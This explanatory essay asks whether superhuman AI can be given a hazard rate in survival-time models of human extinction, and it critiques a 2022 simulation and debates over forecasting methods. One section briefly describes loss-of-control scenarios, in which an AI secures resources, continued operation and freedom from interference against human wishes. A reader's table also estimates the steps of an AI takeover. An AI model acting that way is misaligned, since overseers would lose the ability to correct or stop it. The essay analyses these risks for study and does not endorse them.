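# Can AI That Surpasses Human Ability Be Treated as a Quantifiable Extinction Risk in Survival-Time Models?

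## What a survival-time model needs to know about a threat

A survival-time model estimates how long something will last before a particular event ends it. Medical researchers build such models for patients after a diagnosis. A few researchers have built them for humanity, with human extinction or the destruction of civilisation as the event. The threats they consider usually include nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroid impacts. More recently, the list has included artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses human ability, meaning systems that would outperform people at nearly all cognitive work.

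Researchers tend to treat AI differently from other threats. *Avoiding the Great Filter* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an average of 60 years before a civilisation-ending nuclear war and 193 years for climate change, but describes the danger from AI as "still somewhat abstract". No civilisation-ending nuclear war has happened either, so the lack of past cases cannot by itself explain why the paper gives a number of years for nuclear war but not for AI.

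### Survival, hazard and competing risks

Modellers treat the survival time, the number of years from now until the event, as random and describe it with two functions. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate, h, is the probability per year of the event, given that it has not happened yet. Strictly, h is an instantaneous rate, but when it is small it nearly equals the probability of the event within a year. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a primer for medical researchers, relates the hazard to the current rate of events and survival to their absence so far.

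If the hazard stays the same every year, the two have a simple relation:

S(t) = e^(−ht)

Here e is the constant 2.718, and the mean survival time is 1/h. A hazard of 1% a year gives a mean of 100 years. The chance of surviving those 100 years is e^(−1), or about 37%, and the chance of survival falls to 50% after 69 years. The mean is longer than 69 years because a few very long survival times pull it up, so a mean of 100 years is not a prediction that extinction will come in a century. If the hazard changes over time, the modeller replaces ht with the total hazard accumulated by time t.

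Humanity faces several threats, any of which could cause its extinction first. Statisticians call these competing risks. If the threats are independent, their hazards add, and the survival function is e raised to minus the sum of the cumulative hazards from all causes. *Statistical models versus machine learning for competing risks* gives this form for patients who may relapse or die. If one threat has a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year and another 1 in 500, their combined hazard is 3 in 1,000 a year and the mean survival time is 333 years, shorter than it would be with either threat alone. Leaving a threat out of the sum therefore has the same effect as giving it a hazard of zero, whatever the modeller's reason.

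### A worked example: natural extinction

This arithmetic is cleanest when applied to threats much older than AI. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how large the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together could be. They had no past extinctions of *Homo sapiens* to count, and adding up the risks from known hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes might miss a hazard that nobody has identified. So they used only the length of time that anatomically modern humans have existed, which fossils from Ethiopia show is about 200,000 years.

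Assume a constant hazard h. The probability of lasting 200,000 years is then e^(−200,000h), and one can try out different values of h to see how well each fits with humanity still being here. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the exponent is 200,000 divided by 87,000, or 2.3, and e^(−2.3) is 0.10. A species facing that risk would have had about a 10% chance of lasting as long as humans have. At 1 in 14,000 a year the exponent is 14.3, and the chance falls below one in a million. The paper concludes that the natural risk is likely to be under 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certain to be under 1 in 14,000. A longer record tightens both bounds:

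| Record of survival | Yearly risk that leaves a 10% chance of such a record | Yearly risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 10% is the probability of seeing this record if the risk were that high, not the probability that the risk is that high. The result also sets only an upper limit on the risk, because the record would look the same if the true risk were a hundred times smaller.

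Only a species that survived can look back at its own history, so humans' long record may reflect luck and understate the natural risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that if this risk were very high, the rare species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so quickly, and would see a short history behind them. When they model the arrival of scientific observers as a single chance step, correcting for survivorship raises the 1 in 87,000 bound to roughly 1 in 53,000 at most, however slow the step. The bound fails only if a species needs close to 200,000 years to produce scientists, with almost no chance of doing it sooner. They find this hard to believe, since artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, long before the same behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Extinction rates for other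 mammals provide a check that does not depend on human luck, and the highest of the typical rates they cite, about 1 in 560,000 per species per year, is well below the bound.

### Why the record does not cover new threats

That calculation depends entirely on the length of the record. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute uses a rule of thumb that estimates the annual probability of an event that has never happened as 1 divided by three times the number of years without one. For 200,000 years without extinction, the rule gives about 2 in a million a year. Nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years when he wrote, and for them the same rule gives about 4 in 1,000. The second figure is more than two thousand times the first only because the record is shorter, so the difference is not evidence that nuclear weapons are two thousand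 times as dangerous as nature.

A technology that does not exist yet has a record of length zero. The rule of thumb then divides by zero, and e^(−h × 0) equals 1 for every value of h, so the record cannot rule out any hazard, large or small. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore restrict their bound to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and exclude nuclear weapons and man-made climate change. They also show that a new risk could easily exceed this bound. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper bound for all natural risks combined.

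Baum objects that the long record is a poor guide even to natural hazards. Asteroids and volcanoes have probably changed little in 200,000 years, but the way people live has changed enormously, and the damage depends on both. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraph systems in 1859 would not have harmed people in the Stone Age, but one today could damage power grids, pipelines and satellites. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once in 100 years to once in 500. Pandemics are a bigger problem for the bound, because a disease that once wiped out a single isolated group, and left nothing for archaeologists to find, could now spread around the world.

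The two papers conflict less than this suggests. Baum is mainly concerned with the collapse of civilisation, which is only about 10,000 years old, and a bound on the extinction of the species does not cover that. He accepts that, given the record, a frequent natural hazard that nobody could survive is very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern life can make a natural risk worse. They calculate that, for natural disease to carry a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the old risk by more than 14 on their most cautious bound, or by more than 870 on their tightest. The papers do disagree about whether travel and crowded cities have raised the risk that much, which cannot be settled from old fossils.

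### Four inputs

Without a long record to lean on, a modeller has to supply four things for each threat:

1. a defined end event, such as the death of every human being;
2. a start date, after which the danger exists;
3. a probability, either per year or for a single occasion;
4. the threat's dependence on the other threats in the model.

A survival-time model needs a start date for each threat, because a danger doesn't affect S(t) until it begins. The threat from asteroids predates humans, and the threat from nuclear weapons began in 1945. A hazard of 1% a year would leave humanity a 61% chance of surviving the next 50 years if it began today, and a 74% chance if it began 20 years from now. Drawing the survival curve for AI therefore requires an estimate of when AI will surpass human ability, as well as how dangerous it would be.

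A yearly probability suits a danger that recurs for as long as some condition lasts. If humanity faces a danger only once, while passing through a transition, S(t) drops in a single step and then levels off. The period that a probability covers also matters. Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2019 bound, has put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reuses his figure. Spread evenly, this is about 1 in 100,000 a year. Using that rate in the formula as a constant hazard gives a mean survival time of 100,000 years, although the estimate covers only one century.

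Dependence matters because separately estimated hazards add up properly only when the threats are independent. Causes of death pose the same problem in medical statistics. According to *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, independence is often an unreasonable assumption, and without it a survival curve for one cause alone can't be interpreted as a probability. Global threats are also linked in many ways. Baum describes a government mistaking a small asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack, and reports seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an impact prompted some kind of military reaction. He also describes a pandemic that interrupts a programme of cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere, after which temperatures rise rapidly. It is not obvious whether to attribute the deaths in these cases to the first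 threat or the one it triggers, and a careless model could count them twice or miss them.

An advanced AI system might make other threats worse, but it could also reduce them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considers a superintelligent system that shares human goals and develops protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes. The arrival of such a system would lower other hazards in the sum.

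### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Published figures use several different end events, often under similar names. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible collapse of civilisation means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilised future, though people may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people go on living in comfort.

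"Existential catastrophe" covers all three, since it means extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. "Collapse" on its own is looser. Baum uses it for any large loss of cultural and technological development, whether or not the survivors recover. Research on global catastrophic risk often uses a threshold that is much lower even than this. *No Place to Hide?* gives the usual one as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within months or years.

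These differences change the answer. If AI systems permanently took over the running of the world but left everyone alive and well fed, a model of existential catastrophe would record the end of survival, but a model of extinction would not. Every extinction is an existential catastrophe but the reverse does not hold, so the probability of existential catastrophe is only an upper limit on the probability of extinction and doesn't show how far below it the true figure lies. Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is an upper limit of this kind. The probability of extinction could be much lower. *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, finds it unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are as causes of extinction, however terrible they would be.

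The same gap exists for AI. Researchers who think that AI surpassing human ability could cause extinction describe several ways it might happen. One is loss of control. More resources, continued operation and freedom from interference may help a system that pursues a goal over many steps, whatever the goal is, and a system more capable than its overseers might secure them against human wishes without being hostile to people. Someone could also deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, which requires no loss of control. Competitive pressure could lead companies or states to deploy systems before they understand them, or to hand over decisions they cannot later take back. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss all of these, along with organisational failure, and point out that control could fail before AI surpasses people in every field, if people connect more limited systems to enough important decisions.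 This possibility makes the start date harder to set as well.

None of these routes leads to extinction automatically. People live in widely scattered places and very different circumstances, and some might adapt even after a global disaster. Anyone arguing that a route would end in extinction has to explain why attempts to intervene would fail and why no group would survive. Sienicki and Sienicki lay out this chain of steps but decline to put a number on it. For natural risks, nobody needed to trace such a chain, because 200,000 years of human survival covered every cause, including unknown ones. To get a hazard rate for AI, a modeller has to build it from the separate steps or ask people for their judgement.

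## The 2022 simulation that gave AI a date but no extinction risk

Jiang and colleagues estimated that supercomputers would become as fast as a human brain in 40 years, and listed that number beside their survival times for nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and pandemics. They did not trace the steps from advanced AI to extinction or ask anyone for a judgement. A reader who sees only the list could easily mistake the 40 years for a survival time.

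Jonathan Jiang, the lead author, works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and his group posted the paper in September 2022 as a preprint, without peer review. The "Great Filter" in the title is one proposed reason humans have found no sign of other civilisations: something may destroy nearly all of them before they become detectable. Because of this interest in detection, Jiang and colleagues use an unusual end event. They count a civilisation as destroyed once it has lost too many people, resources or technical abilities to communicate across interstellar distances.

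By this definition, a world reduced to the technology of 1850 would count as destroyed, even with a billion people living in it. The definition is especially awkward for AI, because if AI systems replaced humans and kept the radio telescopes running, the civilisation could still send signals with nobody left alive. The paper does not address this case, and it sometimes uses "human extinction" as if it meant the same thing as the destruction of civilisation.

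### How the simulations produce a number of years

The procedure is much the same for every threat except AI. The program starts in 2022 and draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each year. If the number falls below the threat's probability for that year, the run ends and the program records how long it lasted. Otherwise, it moves on to the next year. After 100,000 runs, it averages these times.

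The large number of runs makes the average stable, but it adds no information about the threat. If the yearly chance is a constant 1 in 60, the average must be near 60 years, and with 100,000 runs, random variation would typically shift it by only about 0.2 years. The serious uncertainty is in the yearly chance itself, which was an input to the simulation. Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error because, they explain, they lacked the information to calculate them.

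| Threat | Result, in years from 2022 | What the simulation dates |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 16 | An influenza outbreak that could grow into an epidemic |
| AI | 40 | Supercomputers reaching an estimate of the brain's speed |
| Nuclear war | 60 | The end of civilisation |
| Climate change | 193 | The end of civilisation |
| Asteroids | 1,754 | An impact by a large asteroid |

The abstract lists nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as the most prominent current threats. It leaves AI off that list and does not mention the 40 years, although 40 is less than 60 or 193. An earlier version of the abstract called the danger from AI "abstract in its sense". The revision, less than three weeks later, changed this to "still somewhat abstract" and added that nobody can confidently dismiss AI's potential to hold civilisation back.

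### Where the 40 years comes from

The AI simulation involves no random draws. It has four steps:

1. Take the speeds of the world's fastest supercomputers from 1993 to 2021, as recorded by the TOP500 project, which ranks the 500 fastest machines twice a year. The unit is the number of arithmetic operations per second, or FLOPS.
2. Convert each speed to its base-10 logarithm. Speeds that grow by a steady percentage then lie on a straight line.
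3. Fit a straight line to the points and extend it into the future.
4. Find the year in which the line reaches an estimate of the human brain's speed, 10^28 operations a second.

The line reaches 10^28 around 2062. Jiang and colleagues take this as the point when supercomputers "and in turn AI systems" become superior to humans. They justify the comparison by arguing that more computing power generally makes AI systems perform better.

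The line fits past speeds well, with a typical error of a factor of about 1.7, or roughly a year of growth. The brain estimate is a much larger source of uncertainty. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest machine in 2021, ran at 4.4 × 10^17 operations a second, so reaching 10^28 requires a little more than ten tenfold increases. On the line, these take 40 years, or about four years each, so every factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the crossing date by about four years.

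The figure of 10^28 comes from a calculation by the physicist Tuszynski (2006) about microtubules, protein filaments in a cell's internal skeleton. He allowed about 100 kilobytes of information for each microtubule, which came to about a gigabyte for each neuron. With ten billion neurons, the brain would hold 10^19 bytes. If the microtubules' states change about a billion times a second, the result is 10^28. The calculation counts how often molecules might change state, whether or not the changes contribute to thought.

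Jiang and colleagues took this number from AI Impacts' web page *Brain performance in FLOPS*, where it was the highest estimate listed. The published estimates there run from 10^12 to 10^28, and AI Impacts warns that some of them do not look credible. Most of them come from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a study of what it would take to copy a particular brain in software. The experts at their workshop thought three levels of detail most plausible for such a copy, which would need 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 operations a second. The engineer Eric Drexler compared tasks that AI systems and parts of the brain both perform, and put the brain's basic functional capacity below 10^15.

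Here is what happens to the crossing date if one keeps the paper's trend and changes only the brain estimate:

| Brain estimate (operations a second) | What it covers | Approximate crossing year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | State changes in microtubules | 2062 |
| 10^25 | A software copy that includes the brain's chemistry | 2050 |
| 10^22 | A software copy of its electrical activity in detail | 2038 |
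| 10^18 | A software copy of neurons as simple spiking units | 2022 |
| 10^15 | Drexler's upper limit for basic functional capacity | 2010 |

The last date is slightly late, since the first machine to reach 10^15 did so in 2008. For the three levels of software copy, Sandberg and Bostrom had projected that supercomputers would be powerful enough in 2019, 2033 and 2044, a few years earlier than this trend gives. A report on brain computation from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, includes a range of 10^13 to 10^17, based on the brain's mechanisms. Fugaku had already passed the top of that range when Jiang and colleagues wrote. By their test, AI may have overtaken people years before the paper appeared, or it may do so in 2062.

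This spread suggests that the test is a poor one. Copying a brain molecule by molecule is a very different task from matching what the brain can do, and a fast computer does nothing clever without suitable software. Sandberg and Bostrom thought brain emulation had a well-defined goal, but they had warned that artificial intelligence had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". The 2022 paper used a number from work on emulation as such a metric for AI.

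Even if the date were right, a survival-time model could take at most a start date from the simulation, because the calculation doesn't include any harm from AI. If the arrival of superior AI carried a 1% chance of ending civilisation, the survival function would drop from 1 to 0.99 in 2062, ignoring every other threat. With a 50% chance, it would drop to 0.5. The simulation would give 40 years in both cases, and also if the chance were zero. Treating the 40 years as a mean survival time, and so as a hazard of 2.5% a year, would also be wrong. It would make the danger as high in 2023 as in 2063, even though the simulation has superior AI arriving only in 2062.

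### The speed limit that supercomputers passed

Jiang and colleagues do not fully believe the date either. They argue that slower hardware progress will make the superiority of AI "a fact of the distant future, if at all". They also doubt that AI, which relies on past data, will match people's ability to adapt to changing situations and imagine the future. The results table still lists the figure as 40, without qualification.

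Their main technical argument was that supercomputers were approaching a limit. They expected a maximum of between 1 and 10 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second), based on the curve of the 500 machines' combined speed. They noted that Fugaku's score had not risen since November 2020, and that its score on a test designed with AI work in mind had stayed at 2.0 exaflops. They also cited TOP500 researchers who had found that a thousandfold improvement used to take 11 years and now took 20.

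Supercomputer speeds have since passed the ceiling. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) put the combined speed at 18.74 exaflops in June 2026, and it reached 19.57 in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). China's LineShine, now the fastest machine, runs at 2.198 exaflops, about five times Fugaku's speed. On the test where Fugaku stayed at 2.0 exaflops, El Capitan in California has reached 16.7. Fugaku's flat scores were weak evidence of a general limit anyway, because a finished machine does not usually get much faster. Progress has been smaller on a third test, HPCG, where the best score has risen from 16 petaflops to 22 (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop).

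The paper was more accurate about the slowdown. Under the straight-line projection behind its 40-year estimate, the fastest machine should have become about 18 times faster in the five years to November 2026. A thousandfold improvement every 20 years implies a speedup of between five and six times, and the actual figure is five. At that slower pace, which the paper's own evidence supports, supercomputers would not reach 10^28 until about 2090, nearly 30 years after the crossing date it reports.

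That slower pace is weak evidence about AI, because the list now leaves out much of the hardware that AI runs on. Only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 ranking, the fewest since it began in 1993, and Tom's Hardware attributes this to the amount of equipment going into AI data centres instead. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research company, that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, the total grows tenfold in two and a half years, compared with four years for the paper's trend. One trend can't simply replace the other, because the total power of chips sold and the speed of a single machine are different quantities. But anyone who uses computing power to estimate when superior AI will arrive has to decide which computers to count.

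They also have to decide what kind of arithmetic to count. The main TOP500 ranking uses 64-bit numbers, but modern hardware works much faster with 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers. A SoftBank machine in Japan scores 0.135 exaflops on the main test and 3.3 on the one that allows mixed precision. Choosing between scores that far apart would move the crossing date by five or six years.

Jiang and colleagues had another reason to think computers were far behind. A brain has to move information between its parts as well as process it, and researchers measure how fast a computer moves information in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The paper gives the brain's performance as 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS and the cost of matching it as $1.489 billion a year. Both figures come from the top of the ranges in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS at a cost of $4,700 to $170,000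 an hour. The low end is about $41 million a year. AI Impacts also placed the brain within a factor of ten of supercomputers that already existed, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that computers are far from nearing it.

### What the other four figures measure

AI's number is a date with no extinction risk attached, but the other four may be survival times. We can check by treating each as the mean survival time under a constant, independent hazard and adding the hazards together. The pandemic figure gives a hazard of 1/16 a year, nuclear war 1/60, climate change 1/193 and asteroids 1/1,754. The sum is 0.085 a year, for a mean survival time of about 12 years. Civilisation's chance of lasting another 50 years would be around 1.4%.

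Jiang and colleagues point out that real survival depends on all the scenarios together, but they do not add them up. The sum is crude because their climate hazard is zero for the first few decades, but removing climate change altogether only raises the mean to between 12 and 13 years. Pandemics account for nearly three-quarters of the total.

**Pandemics.** The 16 years is the average wait for an influenza outbreak, and the paper acknowledges that the outbreak might not even become a pandemic. The way it reaches 16 is also odd. It starts from the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. A standard equation then gives the attack rate, A, the share of the population that catches the disease:

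(1 − A) × e^(R0 × A) = 1

The paper uses an R0 of 1.03, the minimum value for the first wave of the 1918 influenza pandemic. Solving for the attack rate, A, gives about 0.058, so an outbreak would infect about 5.8% of people. The simulation then compares random numbers, apparently one for each year, with this attack rate. A 5.8% yearly chance of an outbreak gives an average of 16 years without one before the first occurs, which matches the published result.

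But the share of people who catch a disease is not the chance that an outbreak starts. With a more contagious virus, the simulation would make new viruses appear more often. The paper's confidence interval for the same R0 is 1.6 to 2.0, which does not include 1.03. An R0 of 1.8 gives an attack rate of about 73%, and the simulation would then produce an outbreak about every 16 months.

**Asteroids.** From NASA's list of objects that might hit Earth, Jiang and colleagues selected two asteroids that need careful monitoring, Bennu and 1950 DA. The simulation uses the higher of their impact probabilities as a constant yearly chance. Its mean of 1,754 years implies a yearly chance of 1 in 1,754, or 0.00057. This appears to be the total chance that Bennu hits Earth at any time up to the year 2300. If so, the simulation applies nearly three centuries of risk every year. Spread evenly over the period,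 the same probability would be about 2 in a million a year, and the mean would be about 490,000 years.

The method also has a fault in the other direction, because a single asteroid can't represent all the objects that might strike, including those astronomers have not found. It also assumes that an impact would end civilisation, although the list of hazardous objects includes some as small as 140 metres across. Jiang and colleagues themselves call for more attention to the assumptions behind this result.

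The simulation does model nuclear war as an end to civilisation. The yearly probability depends only on the total explosive power of the world's nuclear weapons, and the model leaves out crises, false alarms and decisions to launch. The arsenal starts at 12,705 warheads in 2022, then grows or shrinks by a random percentage that averages zero. The probability reaches 100% when there are enough Hiroshima-sized bombs to cover all the world's urban and rural land, which takes about 5.2 million bombs at 10 square kilometres each. Below that number, a polynomial curve links explosive power to probability. The curve's shape depends on how large a war would have to be to cause a nuclear winter, a period of severe cooling under smoke and dust.

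The paper admits that its authors know neither the average power of a warhead nor the threshold for nuclear winter. They tried eight values for the first and six for the second, which gives 48 average survival times. These are nine of them, in years:

| Average warhead (tons of TNT) | Nuclear winter at 10,000 megatons | At 1,000 megatons | At 100 megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 18,636 | 7,717 | 5,001 |
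| 600,000 | 16,121 | 972 | 540 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,846 | 73 | 58 |

The published 60 years is the 58 in the bottom right corner, rounded up. It is the lowest of the 48 values and comes from combining the largest warheads with the lowest threshold. The highest value is more than 300 times as long, and even that is too low under the model's own assumptions, because the program stops any run that reaches 20,000 years. Jiang and colleagues explain that they wanted a minimum, which is reasonable, but the abstract gives 60 years as the average without mentioning that it is the minimum. In their summary, they go further and state that civilisation will not survive beyond 60 years in this case, although with a constant hazard, more than a third of runs would last longer than the mean.

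The climate simulation is the one most similar to the AI simulation. Jiang and colleagues fitted a curve to global temperatures from 1880 to 2021 and extended it with no levelling off. The curve reaches 2°C above the pre-industrial average in 2054. They assumed that the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending disaster is zero until warming reaches 2°C, then rises in a straight line to 99% at 12°C. They chose 12°C because average temperatures in many regions would then be too high for people to live there. They offer no evidence for the straight line, which implies a 30% chance of collapse every year at 5°C of warming.

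The published result of 193 years does not seem to follow from this rule. If temperatures rose by 0.03°C a year after 2054, the yearly chance of collapse would grow by about 0.3 percentage points each year, and the average run would end about 23 years after 2054, or 55 years from the start. With warming at a third of that pace, the average run would end about 72 years from the start. An average of 193 years would require almost no warming after the temperature passed 2°C.

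For both climate change and AI, Jiang and colleagues extended a trend until it crossed a threshold, in 2054 for temperature and in 2062 for computing speed. They then assumed how dangerous each further degree of warming would be, but stopped at the threshold for AI because there were no "actuarial statistics" from which to assign a probability, a phrase they borrow from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. There are no such statistics for the collapse of civilisation at 5°C of warming either. They could have drawn a similar line for AI, from 0% at 10^28 operations a second to 99% at some higher speed, and reported an average survival time from 100,000 runs with about as much evidence behind it as the 193 years.

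## The case that no probability can be justified

Yudkowsky's remark about actuarial statistics comes from a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that reaches a very different conclusion. Yudkowsky (2008) grants that people may be tempted to ignore AI because it is the hardest of the book's risks to discuss. For asteroid strikes, researchers can use statistics to calculate a small yearly probability. For proposed physics disasters, they can use a well-confirmed theory to rule the event out or show that its probability is tiny. Neither method works for AI, and he concludes that this makes an AI catastrophe more worrying.

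In both of his comparisons, the knowledge is reassuring because it sets an upper limit on the risk. Without that limit, the risk could be large, and to that extent he is right. But good statistics could also have set a lower limit, so without them the risk could just as well be one in a million.

Ignorance can still raise the probability a modeller should use. Suppose someone finds it equally plausible that the chance of extinction from AI is 10% or one in a million. The overall probability is the average, just over 5%, and the low value contributes almost nothing to it. If they gave the 10% figure a weight of only 1%, the average would be about 0.1%. The result depends on the weights, and a lack of statistics gives no basis for choosing them.

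Jiang and colleagues quote the sentence about statistics without the conclusion that follows it. They infer that AI should get a date instead of a probability. This inference is weaker than Yudkowsky's, because they concede in their own summary that other threats in the simulation also lacked such statistics. In a 2016 comment on the economics site Econlib, Yudkowsky wrote that only probabilities matter and that timing, which the simulation uses for AI, is the hardest thing to forecast about advanced AI. If asked for a specific year, he would answer that neither he nor anyone else has good knowledge of it.

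### Looking for past cases

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that nobody can yet justify a probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they ask readers to imagine that the two of them predict an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would accept that number without evidence, and they want people to treat numbers about AI the same way. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by counting past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking for trust in their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three methods fail for extinction from AI.

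Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the past records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, since the insurer could pick drivers of the same age, in the same city or with the same car, but the estimates might differ by only 20% or so. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that no country had left the eurozone by 2015, but that forecasters could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

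Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such comparisons can help in politics. People have proposed comparing AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They reply that none of these provides information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how much the choice of reference class can change the estimate. People have made about a hundred major inventions since they took up farming, and none of them killed everyone. Baum's rule of thumb, applied to inventions instead of years, would put the risk from the next one at about 1 in 300. Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one,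 such as *Homo erectus* after *Homo habilis*. By his account, the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second count is loose natural history, but we can't tell from the numbers alone which class AI belongs in.

Defenders of forecasting answer that people can make useful estimates without a well-defined reference class. In December 2021 Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Press commentary was divided. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December and 45% in late January, then jumped to 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This example is a fair reply to anyone who rejects all probabilities for unusual events, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't take that position. It is less helpful for AI, because forecasters had a precedent in Russia's 2014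 seizure of Crimea and saw within weeks whether they were right.

Their point about past cases therefore holds if we treat it, as they do, as a matter of degree. Analogies can suggest how AI could go wrong, but they do not give a frequency.

### What a theory would have to supply

Scientists can deduce the probability of an asteroid impact that would end civilisation, even though nobody has observed one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because the system is purely physical, whereas the unknowns with AI are technological progress and how people govern it. They discuss attempts to predict how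 much computing power human-level AI would need by estimating how much computation the brain does, which is the method behind the 2022 simulation's 40 years. They object that these attempts rest on far weaker assumptions and do not address loss of control at all.

Plenty of data would not be enough either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, which is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure very seriously, because the observed death tolls span about three factors of ten and the extrapolation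 adds seven more. If the line bent very slightly downwards, the answer could be a thousand times lower. titotal adds that even for asteroids, nobody has data on whether people would succeed in deflecting a large one.

Any single probability of extinction from AI includes a forecast of what companies and governments will do. An asteroid estimate can give the risk if nobody intervenes, and a climate estimate can assume that nobody tries to cut emissions. A reader who commented on the essay at AI as Normal Technology pointed out that AI has no such clean baseline. AI would not exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of product development. A modeller could give a separate figure for each policy, but would then have to justify several figures instead of one.

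Some of the essay's readers proposed writing the assumptions down and testing which of them matter most. One did roughly this for an AI takeover:

| Step, given the steps before it | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|
| People build AI of general human ability | 95% |
| They build powerful agents before making AI safe becomes easy | 65% |
| Some powerful agents end up with the wrong aims | 20% |
| Those agents are able to take over | 50% |
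| No well-behaved AI stops them | 15% |

The product is a little under 1%. Doubling just the 20% and the 15% raises it to nearly 4%, and halving them lowers it to about 0.2%. The list makes the disagreement easier to locate, but each entry is still a judgement.

Long chains of probabilities can also bias an estimate in one direction. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Silver's mistake was probably ignoring how closely the stages were connected, since a candidate strong enough to pass one was more likely to pass the next.

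### Why a good track record may not help

Without frequencies or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement. In the largest forecasting tournament on these risks, the probabilities given by a relatively worried AI expert and a relatively unworried specialist forecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. People often choose between forecasters by comparing their records, and two rules for scoring those records are common. Let p be the probability that a forecaster assigned to an event, and let o equal 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

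Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

A lower Brier score is better, and so is a logarithmic score closer to zero. Consider two forecasters who disagree about a rare event:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000000000001 | 1.00 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |

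If the true probability is one in a million, a forecaster who answers 1% is wrong by a factor of 10,000, but nearly always loses only 0.0001 of a point under the Brier score or 0.01 under the logarithmic score. Luck has a far larger effect. A 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G each predict their own set of events. The true probabilities lie evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the truth. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. F is better by construction, so how many forecasts would each have to make before F had a 95% chance of the better average score? Their answer is on the order of a hundred million under logarithmic scoring and a trillion under the Brier score. The reasoning, which they give in rough orders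 of magnitude, goes like this:

1. F and G behave differently only when the true probability is below 1%, which is one event in a hundred.
2. On those events, F's average advantage is around 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score.
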